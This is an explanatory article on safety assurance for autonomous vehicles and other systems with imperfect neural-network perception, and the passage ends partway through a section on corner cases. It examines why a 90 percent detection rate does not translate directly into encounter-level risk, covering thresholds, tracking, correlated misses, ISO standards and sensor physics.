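# Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Imperfect and Opaque Perception

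## How autonomous systems perceive and how their safety is argued

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person's decision. Examples include driverless cars and trains, drones, and self-steering machines in mines and warehouses. *Perception* is the part of the system that turns raw sensor signals into a description of what is nearby and how it is moving. *Safety assurance* is the work of showing that the system's risk is acceptable, both before it operates near people and for as long as it runs.

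Perception makes that work hard. Engineers train a neural network on labelled images rather than writing rules for recognising a pedestrian in any coat, posture and weather. The network finds most pedestrians but misses some, for reasons that are difficult to inspect. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, a 2018 blog post for the University of York, Simon Burton described perception as something of a bottleneck in the safety argument. Burton, a safety expert at the car supplier Bosch, asked how a system can react safely to an obstacle that it has not "seen".

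### From a pedestrian to the brakes

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) divides an autonomous system into four elements: Sense, Understand, Decide and Act. An automated car has to go through all four before it slows down for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of it.

Sensing usually starts with cameras, which are cheap, robust and suited to roads designed for human vision. But cameras are poor at measuring distance and work less well in low light or in scenes that mix glare with deep shadow. Manufacturers therefore tend to add lidar, which times the echoes of laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves.

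The next component is the detector, a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. The scores can change sharply between nearly identical images. In Burton's illustration, a network scores an object in one video frame as 83 percent pedestrian. In the next frame, which a person could not tell from the first, it scores the same object as 26 percent pedestrian and 67 percent road sign. Developers set a threshold and discard any box that scores below it. If a pedestrian scores below the threshold, the output is the same as if the pedestrian were not there. A detector's *detection rate* (or *recall*) is the share of the objects present that it reports, and its *miss rate* is the share it fails to report.

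A camera may deliver ten or more images a second, so the system rarely has to rely on a single image. A *tracker* links detections of the same object across successive images, estimates the object's speed, and keeps tracking it for a while if the detector misses it. Some designs also combine data from different sensors at this stage. The racing system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) produces separate detections from cameras, lidars and radars, then merges them. Its tracker corrects for detection delays and uses prior knowledge of how cars move and of the track's layout.

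How long a tracker keeps an object in memory after detection fails matters greatly for safety. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, analyse a car approaching a stopped car. Their tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and by a physics-based calculation, five more misses lead to a crash. At 40 km/h and ten images a second, figures they assume elsewhere in the same example, the moving car travels about 1.1 metres per image, or about 16 metres in the 1.4 seconds that fourteen consecutive misses take.

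The tracker's output goes into the *world model*, the system's internal picture of the drivable road, the signals, the other road users and the vehicle's own state. This picture is sparse. In conventional designs, as *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes them, each stage often passes on only selected quantities such as position, velocity and acceleration. The pixels may well have held a faint trace of the pedestrian, but the later stages don't receive it. Errors also build up from one stage to the next, and designers of these modular systems have not yet demonstrated a practical fix that runs fast enough. Some newer designs train the whole chain as one model, "end to end". Defenders of separate modules reply that engineers can upgrade one part alone and can tell more easily where an error arose, which helps in arguing safety.

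The software that picks the action, the *planner*, can be quite simple. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, study a class of braking controllers in which every object $o$ in the world model $S$ has a state $x(o)$ (its distance, sideways position and time to collision) and that state produces a braking demand $d(x(o))$ of zero or more. The largest demand sets the action:

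$$\text{action}(S) = \max\{a : \tau_a \le \max_{o \in S} d(x(o))\}$$

Here the actions $a$ range from keeping speed, through decelerating, to braking hard, and $\tau_a$ is the demand at which each one starts. With no objects in $S$, the demand is zero. Missing a pedestrian well away from the car's path changes nothing, because that pedestrian would create no demand. But a pedestrian in the path also creates no demand if they are missing from $S$. The car then keeps its speed if nothing else is near, or brakes too gently if the controller is responding to a slower vehicle further on. Pham Cong and colleagues illustrate this problem with a car that decelerates for the vehicle ahead when it should brake hard for an undetected vehicle cutting in closer. In these cases, the brakes and everything else downstream of the detector work correctly.

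### The world model as ground truth

Molloy and McDermid state that the decision-making element has to treat the world model as "ground truth", because it has no other source to check the model against. A correct decision algorithm can therefore produce unsafe behaviour if the model is misleading enough. They call the dangerous condition a *hazardous internal system state*, meaning that the system's model of its environment, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. The word "significantly" is needed because signals take time to arrive, software takes time to process them, and sensors have finite resolution, so every world model is slightly out of date and imprecise.

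In older sensing systems, a person interpreted the sensor's output. Someone reading a radar screen can adjust the set or look out of the window. On the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, drivers must still watch the road at levels up to Level 2. This safeguard fails if the person supervising looks away, as the US National Transportation Safety Board found after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. From Level 3 upwards, the driver may attend to something else while the system drives. At Level 3 the driver must take over on request, but a pedestrian missing from the system's world model will not trigger that request.

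### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers have a fixed vocabulary for what can follow. For cars, much of it comes from two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), and ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

ISO 26262 defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a car driving toward a person without braking. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a behaviour of the whole vehicle, so a missed detection may cause a hazard but is not one itself. In ISO's model, a hazard leads to harm only if it occurs in a situation where it can injure someone and the people involved fail to gain control of it in time.

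Both standards define safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, not all risk. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so someone has to set a limit. ISO 21448 gives the example of using traffic statistics to set a tolerable number of kilometres per accident.

A safety claim must also state where it applies. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, including places, times, weather and the vehicle's speed. Salvi and colleagues define one for a publicly available detector. It covers city streets and highways, by day, at dawn or dusk and at night, in clear, partly cloudy, overcast or snowy weather. It does not include rain or fog, so the safety claim does not cover them. It also excludes conditions in which the detector proved unreliable, such as clear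 nights on city streets when the brightness, contrast and clearness of the image match a certain poor pattern.

An *assurance case*, or *safety case*, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover different causes of hazards. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction is a departure from the system's design, caused by either a random hardware failure, such as a component breaking, or a systematic failure, such as a programming error. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe when carried out as designed.

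ISO 21448 drops that assumption. It defines the *safety of the intended functionality* as the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*, which are limits in what a system can do when nothing is broken. It takes its definition of "hazard" from the older standard but changes the cause from "malfunctioning" behaviour to "hazardous" behaviour. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, as when nobody provided for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. It causes no harm until a *triggering condition*, such as low sun, activates it. The component then gives a deficient output, such as a list of objects with a pedestrian missing, which contributes, alone or with other outputs, to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

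A missed pedestrian usually fits this second standard. The camera and processor work correctly and the network is the one the developers released, but the pedestrian's score still falls below the threshold because a van hides half of the pedestrian. ISO's list of the causes of hazardous behaviour in fault-free systems begins with a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly, and ISO considers such causes particularly relevant to machine learning. Outright sensor failure is less common. Molloy and McDermid describe visual sensors as a mature technology in which total failure has become rather rare, though they add that manufacturers control intermittent failures and processing errors less well.

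Some misses do begin with a fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies problems with outward-looking sensors, places a light detector that has lost sensitivity, a firmware crash and most calibration errors under ISO 26262. It places dirt on a radar's cover, scattering by particles in the air and stray reflections under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls between the two standards. The boundary is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures.

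A learned detector can fall under either heading. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), for such components. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its insufficiencies. ISO judged it impossible to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast, so the document concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument. The two older standards are also changing. ISO registered a working-draft study for the second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026, and the comment period on a new draft of the ISO 26262 vocabulary closed in March.

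### From a detection rate to a verdict

Suppose tests show that a detector finds about 90 percent of objects in average conditions. One argument concludes from this figure that nobody can call the system safe. It counts *encounters*, which are occasions when the system must detect something in time to avoid harm. An encounter usually spans many images. The argument has four premises.

1. The 90 percent is the share of dangerous encounters detected. Out of ten occasions on which a pedestrian is in the car's way, the detector catches nine.
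2. The rate holds in the conditions where danger arises. It is the same at night, in the rain, or for a child half hidden by a parked van as it is on average.
3. Nothing else stands between a miss and harm. Neither another sensor nor a monitoring function prevents the collision, and the pedestrian does not jump clear.
4. An opaque model allows no evidence beyond its measured rate. *Opacity* means that nobody can read from the network why it gives an output or where it will fail, so the 90 percent is all that an assurance case has to work with.

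Conclusion: one danger in ten goes unprevented, and nobody can assure the system.

The "one in ten" comes from the first three premises. Leaving aside harm that occurs in spite of a detection, the probability of harm in a dangerous encounter is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{miss})$$

Premises 1 and 2 set the first factor at 0.1, and premise 3 sets the second at 1. Premise 4 is meant to rule out the reply that other kinds of evidence might show the system to be safer than this product suggests. The verdict also depends on the assumption that no one would accept a rate of one in ten. At that rate, a car that had one dangerous encounter a month would cause harm about once every ten months.

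## What a detection rate of 90 percent measures

A detection rate of 90 percent means that the detector reproduced 90 percent of the boxes that people had drawn around every object of interest in a set of test images. Testers count an object again in each image where it appears, so a pedestrian who spends five seconds in front of a camera that takes ten images a second adds fifty boxes to the count. Premise 1 wrongly equates this rate with catching nine dangers out of ten.

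Suppose that 100 pedestrians each appear in fifty images and that the detector misses 500 of the 5,000 boxes. If it missed every pedestrian in five scattered images, a tracker would bridge such short gaps, and the car would probably brake for all 100 people. If it missed ten pedestrians in all fifty of their images and the other ninety in none, the car would drive at ten people without braking. The detection rate is 90 percent in both cases, but Premise 1 holds only if the misses all fall on the same ten people.

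### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The standard figures come from three counts. True positives (TP) are objects that the detector reports, false negatives (FN) are objects that it misses, and false positives (FP) are reports with no object behind them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1-\text{recall} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

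*Precision* is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. A detector with 90 percent recall and 50 percent precision finds nine objects in ten and raises one false alarm for every object it finds.

*ROD-Dataset* (2026) compares detectors for a device that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians of obstacles. A false alarm gives the user an unnecessary buzz, but a miss means the user walks into something, so the paper's rule is that "precision governs annoyance, recall governs safety". Si, Krini and colleagues (2022), in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, make a similar distinction for automated cars, saying that recall affects pedestrians' safety and precision affects passengers' comfort. This understates the danger of false alarms. A car that brakes hard on a highway for a road sign endangers whoever is driving behind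 it, which is why ISO uses this case to illustrate a hazard. Developers therefore can't raise recall just by having the detector report everything.

They can trade one error for the other, though, by moving the threshold below which the system discards a box. A lower threshold turns some misses into detections and lets in more false alarms. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 labelled pedestrians from 31 European cities, at four thresholds each. The miss rates for three of the detectors, in percent, were:

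| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| F2DNet | 3.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 51.3 |

F2DNet, a network built to detect pedestrians, thus finds 96, 89, 80 or 60 percent of them, depending on the threshold the developer picks. The same threshold also gives different results for different networks. At 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22 percent of pedestrians on average, ranging from 6 percent for Cascade R-CNN to 42 percent for MGAN. A detection rate is therefore incomplete without the threshold and the false alarms that come with it.

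Khoshkdahan and colleagues do not report how many false alarms each threshold produced. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how many false alarms accompany a low miss rate. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors and looked for the threshold at which each one missed the fewest pedestrians close to the car. At those thresholds, 37 of the detectors missed none of the 348 pedestrians in that group, and the other seven missed one each. But even the detector with the fewest "ghosts", meaning boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, produced 0.48 of them per image. At ten images a second, that would be about five ghosts every second. A tracker would discard many of them, but a car that responded to every one could hardly drive.

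### Which boxes match, and which objects count

A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the box that a person drew, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the detected box $D$ and the true box $G$ share, divided by the total area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

Benchmarks differ in the IoU they require for a detection. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* that the Pascal VOC benchmark requires an IoU of 0.5, while the driving benchmark KITTI uses thresholds as high as 0.7. A box of exactly the right size that sits a quarter of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.75 divided by 1.25, or 0.6. It counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as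 both a missed object and a false alarm, although the planner receives the same box in both cases.

How much overlap a detection should need to count depends on how the rest of the system uses the box. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) added random errors to the position of a simulated jaywalker, with a typical size of up to 12 percent of the distance. The errors did not greatly change how much room the car left. They conclude that overlap is a poor test of a detection and that a simple limit on distance would work better. A car that has to squeeze past a cyclist might well need a stricter test.

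Distance changes the figure even more. *Foundation4D* (2026) reports results as *mean average precision* (mAP), which averages precision over the recall levels that different thresholds produce, and then over kinds of object. mAP is not a detection rate, but missed objects lower it. For the five main kinds of object, the system scored 52 percent within 64 metres, 40 percent within 108 metres, and 11 percent between 108 and 200 metres. Even a detector that does well close to the car will therefore have a poor average on a dataset with many distant objects.

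This is Feifel and colleagues' main complaint about their own field. Researchers in pedestrian detection usually report results for a "reasonable" group of people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible, and most of that group is far from the car. Feifel and colleagues instead sorted people by whether the car could still stop for them. They calculated that an automated car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road, with 0.4 seconds of processing time, needs 22 metres to stop, and they counted clearly visible pedestrians within that distance as the foreground.

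The best design missed 9.1 percent of the reasonable group and 3.8 percent of the foreground. Both figures are averages over nine thresholds, chosen to give between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. When only ghosts counted as false alarms, and a slightly misplaced box around a real person was no longer penalised, the foreground figure fell to 1.6 percent. The same design, tested on the same images, therefore detects 91, 96 or 98 percent of pedestrians, depending on which pedestrians and which false alarms are counted. The design that ranked second on the reasonable group ranked last on the foreground when only ghosts counted.

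These lower figures also need care, because the 22-metre cut-off is for a speed of 30 km/h. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, and many people in the background group would become urgent. The foreground group also leaves out pedestrians who are largely hidden by cars, street furniture or other people, who make up 932 of the 2,549 that Feifel and colleagues sorted. Detectors do much worse on hidden pedestrians, such as a child about to step out from behind a van.

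Averaging over kinds of object can mislead in the same way. In *ROD-Dataset*, people and cars make up 36 percent of the objects in the test images, so a detector could have high overall recall while missing every fire hydrant.

Other recent results are well below 90 percent. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) starts from a detector that finds 64 percent of the people in COCO, a general collection of photographs. *RAMS* (2026) tested three small detectors on the kind of computer that fits in a vehicle or robot. The detectors found 24, 41 and 59 percent of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, while precision fell from 62 to 34 percent across the three. These figures are not directly comparable, because the images, thresholds and matching rules differ. Still, they suggest that 90 percent is a good result for a mixed collection of images but an ordinary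 one for people who are close and in plain view.

### Weighting errors by the harm they could do

Several groups have tried to make the score account for danger. At each moment of a test drive, Volk and colleagues project the motion of the car and all other road users over the car's braking time plus ten percent. They count an object as relevant if it would come closer than a set safety distance. If the detector has missed a relevant object, they estimate the speed of impact and multiply the score for that image by a penalty factor. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would do almost no harm, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death.

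One of Volk and colleagues' scenes has nine road users. The detector finds five of them and makes no false detections, so recall is 56 percent and precision 100 percent. But one of the four it misses is a cyclist the car could hit, so the safety score is 0. Of three older detectors tested on a simulated motorway, RRC found the fewest objects (4 percent, against 23 percent for YOLOv3 and 10 percent for Faster R-CNN). It still got the highest safety score (0.19, against 0.14 and 0.11 for the other two) because it found the most objects the car might hit. The ranking is the interesting result here, since all three scores fall in the band the paper labels "insufficient, high risk of fatality".

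The penalty factors are a matter of judgement, and nobody has derived them from crash data. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could check their score better, by comparing it with collisions in simulation. They start from two boxes around a truck ahead that have the same IoU, although one places the truck farther away than it is, which could make the car brake late. Their score is high when the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. Boxes that are too big or too close lose little.

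Across a set of detectors, mAP had a correlation of 0.70 with the simulated collision rate, so differences in mAP account for only about half of the variation in collisions (0.70² = 0.49). The correlation was 0.81 for NDS, a common benchmark score, and 0.93 for NDS combined with the new score.

Liao and colleagues then trained SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from sensor data, with an extra penalty for boxes that fail to cover the near side of an object. The collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, a reduction of nearly 30 percent. The benchmark score, NDS, also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so an engineer who chose between the two versions by NDS would pick the one that collides more.

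### From images to encounters

A weighted score still adds up errors image by image, and studies differ in what they count as an error in an image. In *RAMS*, the smallest detector missed 76 percent of vulnerable road users but had a "frame miss rate" of 55 percent, and the largest missed 41 percent with a frame miss rate of 19.5 percent. The frame miss rates are probably lower because an image counts as a miss only if the detector finds nobody in it.

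*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies a much stricter rule, counting an image as an error if a lidar detector misses even one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. By that rule, 918 of 6,019 images, or 15 percent, contained an error. The figure depends heavily on traffic. If a detector has a 95 percent chance of finding each object, independently of the others, it will miss at least one object in 14 percent of images that contain three.

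None of these rates measures the share of encounters in which the system fails. The 6,019 images come from 150 drives of 20 seconds each, with about forty labelled images per drive. The 918 errors could include every labelled image from about 23 drives, or they could be spread across all 150 drives, with about six in each.

Piazzoni and colleagues tested how collisions depend on the detection rate and on how long each gap in detection lasts. They replaced the perception in Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a model that passes on the true positions of objects but drops them at random, for periods whose average length the researchers could set. The simulated car had to follow another vehicle up to a red light, and they ran each setting at least thirty times. Raising the detection rate above about 75 percent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps had a much larger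 effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle ahead only a small part of the time.

That result comes from one driving system and one simple task, in which the vehicle ahead is always in the car's path. The result was different in another of their scenarios, where a pedestrian crosses the road. The system detects the pedestrian in every image, a detection rate of 100 percent, but sometimes fails to link a detection to the previous one. Each time, it treats the pedestrian as a new object and has no estimate of the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of losing the link approached one half, the system could no longer predict that the pedestrian would cross, and it did not brake.

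On a highway, a short gap in detection can cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which the vehicle ahead briefly disappears from perception. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, 27 percent of the runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had reappeared before the collision, but the controller treated it as newly detected and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. A half-second gap in a ten-second approach still leaves a detection rate of 95 percent.

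A detection rate can't be converted into a collision rate without knowing how the misses cluster. In Salvi and colleagues' example of a stopped car, a crash requires the detector to miss the car in fourteen consecutive images. If it misses the car in each image independently with probability 0.1, the probability of missing it in all fourteen is $0.1^{14}$, or one in a hundred trillion. If whatever makes it miss the car in one image also makes it miss the car in the other thirteen, the probability is one in ten.

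### A no-entry sign and twelve images

A safety engineer can also start from the encounter and work back to the detection rate needed for each image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew when the aircraft nears a prohibited area. The pilots watch for the signs too, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation rules allow once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses this limit to derive a *safety objective*, the highest accepted probability of a harmful event. Under this objective, the detector and its software may fail to confirm a real sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

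The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the aircraft then slows at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. This arithmetic is not in the paper, which takes the detection window from an earlier study. The system checks 12 images and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, in any order.

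The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven images or more. Let $p$ be the probability of a miss in one image, and assume *independence*, meaning that a miss in one image makes a miss in another no more likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly $i$ misses. It multiplies the probability of $i$ misses and $12-i$ detections by the number of orders in which they can occur. (The paper prints the last exponent as $n-1$ instead of $n-i$, but its break-even figure fits the correct formula.)

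With $p = 0.1$ the sum is about 0.00005, so the system would miss the sign about 5 times in 100,000, a quarter of what the objective allows. The calculated probability reaches the objective's limit at a miss rate of about 0.124 per image. To leave some margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which is a recall of at least 90 percent.

In this system, then, the safety requirement is a detection rate of 90 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 90 percent is too low for any system to be safe. The figure depends on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, a rule that required five detections would allow a miss rate of about 0.17 per image, and a rule that required seven would allow about 0.08. (Pai reads slightly higher values off a graph.) An earlier study of the same braking system used five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, based on a calculation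 that Pai considers weakly justified.

A looser rule would also raise more false alarms by confirming signs that aren't there. Pai leaves false alarms for future work and admits that the requirements are too optimistic without accounting for them.

### When the images share one fate

The twelve images show the same sign, from nearly the same angle, in the same light and through the same lens. If glare washes out the sign in one image, it probably does so in the next. In the extreme case, the detector either finds the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. Recall on the test images would still be 90 percent, but the probability of missing the sign altogether would be 1 in 10, the same as for a single image. That is 500 times the objective, a comparison that Pai does not make.

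Real sequences lie somewhere in between. To see how much correlation the objective can stand, let each sign have its own miss rate per image, with some signs easier and some harder, and let the average stay at 0.1. If the miss rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities that vary, the formula needs only one more number, the correlation between two images of the same sign. These results are not in Pai's paper:

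| Correlation between images of one sign | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.25 times |
| 0.01 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 0.9 times |
| 0.1 | 81 in 10,000 | about 40 times |
| 1 (one shared fate) | 1,000 in 10,000 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.01 leaves almost no margin. At 0.1, which most statisticians would call weak, the system misses about forty times as many signs as the objective allows. Distributing the misses differently would change these figures somewhat, but the result depends far more on the correlation than on whether recall is 88 or 92 percent.

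Pai does not report a measured correlation for runway signs. Research on road vehicles suggests it is unlikely to be close to zero. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, write that "detections at nearby timesteps are highly correlated", because lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it. In their example, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three time steps, probably because black surfaces absorb the laser light, and then finds it again.

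Suppose the tracker initially assigns a 99.9 percent probability that the car exists, and the probability of a miss is 5 percent. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent, three in a row reduce the probability that the car exists to 11 percent. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability is still 87.5 percent. A tracker that assumes independence is therefore likely to drop a car that is still there. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) likewise assumes that an unsafe area that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next, so it makes its safety bound more conservative.

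The independence assumption makes modest detectors look very good. Si and colleagues illustrate a simple voting scheme with a detector whose average precision for people is 90.2 percent. They treat this figure as the probability of a correct detection, have the system accept an object that appears in at least two of three independent images, and calculate a probability of 97.3 percent. But average precision is not a detection rate, and three successive images from a car's camera are not independent. If the detector is always either right on all three images or wrong on all three, voting leaves the figure at 90.2 percent.

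Pai acknowledges that the binomial model's assumption of independence is false, because successive images are correlated and the network always gives the same answer to the same input, but argues that the model serves only to set requirements. Developers must then verify the finished system on real, correlated sequences against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

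This is sound advice on testing, but it leaves little use for the per-image figure. Meeting the 90 percent requirement is neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the safety objective. A detector that misses one sign in ten in all twelve images, and finds the rest in every image, meets the requirement exactly but misses signs 500 times as often as the safety objective allows. A detector that finds every sign in exactly six of its twelve images has a recall of only 50 percent but never misses a sign. The 90 percent figure can't stand in for the rate of missed signs, but it is useful as a design target because a team needs something to aim at before it has a system to test.

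Pai sometimes overstates what the derived requirements cover, calling them a "tolerable worst-case" on the grounds that random misses lie between perfect detection and consistent failure. By that ordering, the worst case is consistent failure, which requirements derived from random misses do not cover.

A per-image rate can support a claim about encounters if somebody shows how the two are connected. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, connects them with a "linking expression", a formula that uses the probabilities of errors in single images to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. The formula may have to change with the cause of the errors. *The missing link* allows errors to be treated as independent when rain or snow makes the detector misplace an object, since each disturbance is a separate event. A truck parked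 in front of a sign would need a different formula, because it blocks the view in image after image.

Without such a formula and evidence for it, testers have to count missed signs or pedestrians directly. Twelve images of one sign then count as one trial, so a collection of 12,000 images may contain only 1,000 trials. Premise 1 would also require the number of missed signs or pedestrians, which testers can't work out from a recall of 90 percent.

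## Average conditions and the conditions in which detection fails

A detector's miss rate varies widely with light, weather, distance and the appearance of the person in the road. A small share of difficult encounters can account for nearly all the objects that a system misses altogether. Premise 2, however, assumes that a detector that finds 90 percent of objects on average also finds 90 percent of them in dangerous situations.

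### Two conditions with one average

Take again the taxiing aircraft whose system confirms a no-entry sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. Suppose that the miss rate per image is 0.05 in 90 percent of encounters and 0.55 in the other 10 percent, perhaps because of low sun. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.10$$

so the detector meets Pai's requirement of 90 percent recall. Suppose also that misses are independent within each encounter, as Pai's formula assumes. These miss rates are invented, and the calculation is not in Pai's paper:

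| Encounters | Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions (90 percent) | 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| Bad conditions (10 percent) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.10 on average | 0.053 |
| For comparison: the average rate in every encounter | 0.10 | 0.00005 |

The system misses about 5.3 percent of signs, roughly 1,000 times as many as it would miss if every encounter had the average rate and about 260 times the limit set by the safety objective. Almost all the missed signs come from the bad conditions. At these miss rates, the system could meet the objective only if no more than about one encounter in 2,600 took place in bad conditions.

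Varying conditions are also one source of the correlation between images that undermined Pai's calculation. A miss in one image is evidence that conditions are bad, so the detector is more likely to miss the sign in the next image too. In this example the correlation is 0.25, even though misses are independent under any given conditions.

The original argument's miss rate of "one in ten" is wrong in both conditions here. The system misses about one sign in two million in good conditions and more than half in bad ones.

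### What the sensors fail to pick up

Some of this variation comes from physics. A camera depends on light from elsewhere, so it does poorly in the dark, and too much light is also a problem. Ponn, Müller and Diermeyer (2020), in *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles*, model a camera's signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N_{\text{object}}}{N_{\text{noise}} + N_{\text{sun}}}$$

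where each $N$ is a number of electrons that light or heat releases in the camera's chip. When the sun shines straight into the lens, $N_{\text{sun}}$ grows and the ratio falls, although the pedestrian reflects as much light as before.

Fog removes contrast. The synthetic driving dataset *FogDrive* (2026) uses a standard formula from atmospheric optics for the brightness $I$ of an object at distance $d$:

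$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

$J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $\beta$ grows with the fog's density. As $t$ shrinks with distance, the object fades into the fog. *FogDrive* defines visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, and its dense fog has a visibility of about 50 metres. By this formula, dense fog leaves 27 percent of the contrast at 22 metres, the distance Feifel and colleagues calculated for stopping from 30 km/h on a slippery road. At 45 metres, the stopping distance from 50 km/h, it leaves 7 percent.

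Lidar and radar supply their own signal, so they work in the dark. But the signal has to travel out and back, and in the model that Ponn and colleagues use, the power that returns is

$$P_{\text{received}} \propto \frac{\sigma}{R^4\,L(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the distance, $L$ represents losses in the air, and $\sigma$ is the object's *cross-section*, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Doubling the distance cuts the returning power to a sixteenth, and losses in the air reduce it further. Ponn and colleagues set the cross-section at 1 square metre for a pedestrian and 100 for a car. Without those losses, a pedestrian 40 metres away returns about as much power as a car 126 metres away.

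*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes how lidar in rain loses points with distance and picks up false ones close to the car. Dense fog also shortens lidar's usable range. *AD$^2$* (2026) reports that even in clear air, lidar detects dark and mirror-like surfaces poorly and leaves gaps between its scanning layers. Lidar also has difficulty with glass.

Radar copes best with bad weather. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates it "very good" in those conditions, and cameras and lidar "poor". However, radar has coarse resolution and can't reliably tell types of obstacle apart at long range, and wood and glass may be nearly invisible to it, as *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) notes. Radar may therefore show that something is in the fog without showing that it is a person. A parked van largely blocks all three sensors.

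Some detection failures that look like physical limits can result from signal processing. Conventional lidar processing keeps only the peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that this step discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog, so a system that keeps the whole signal may recover some of them.

### What the model has not learned

If a person can easily find the pedestrian in an image that the detector got wrong, the sensor did its job and the limit lies in the model. Such failures are common when something is rare in the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a *corner case* as a sensor reading $x$ with a correct label $y$ that almost never occurs in the training data $D$:

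$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0$$

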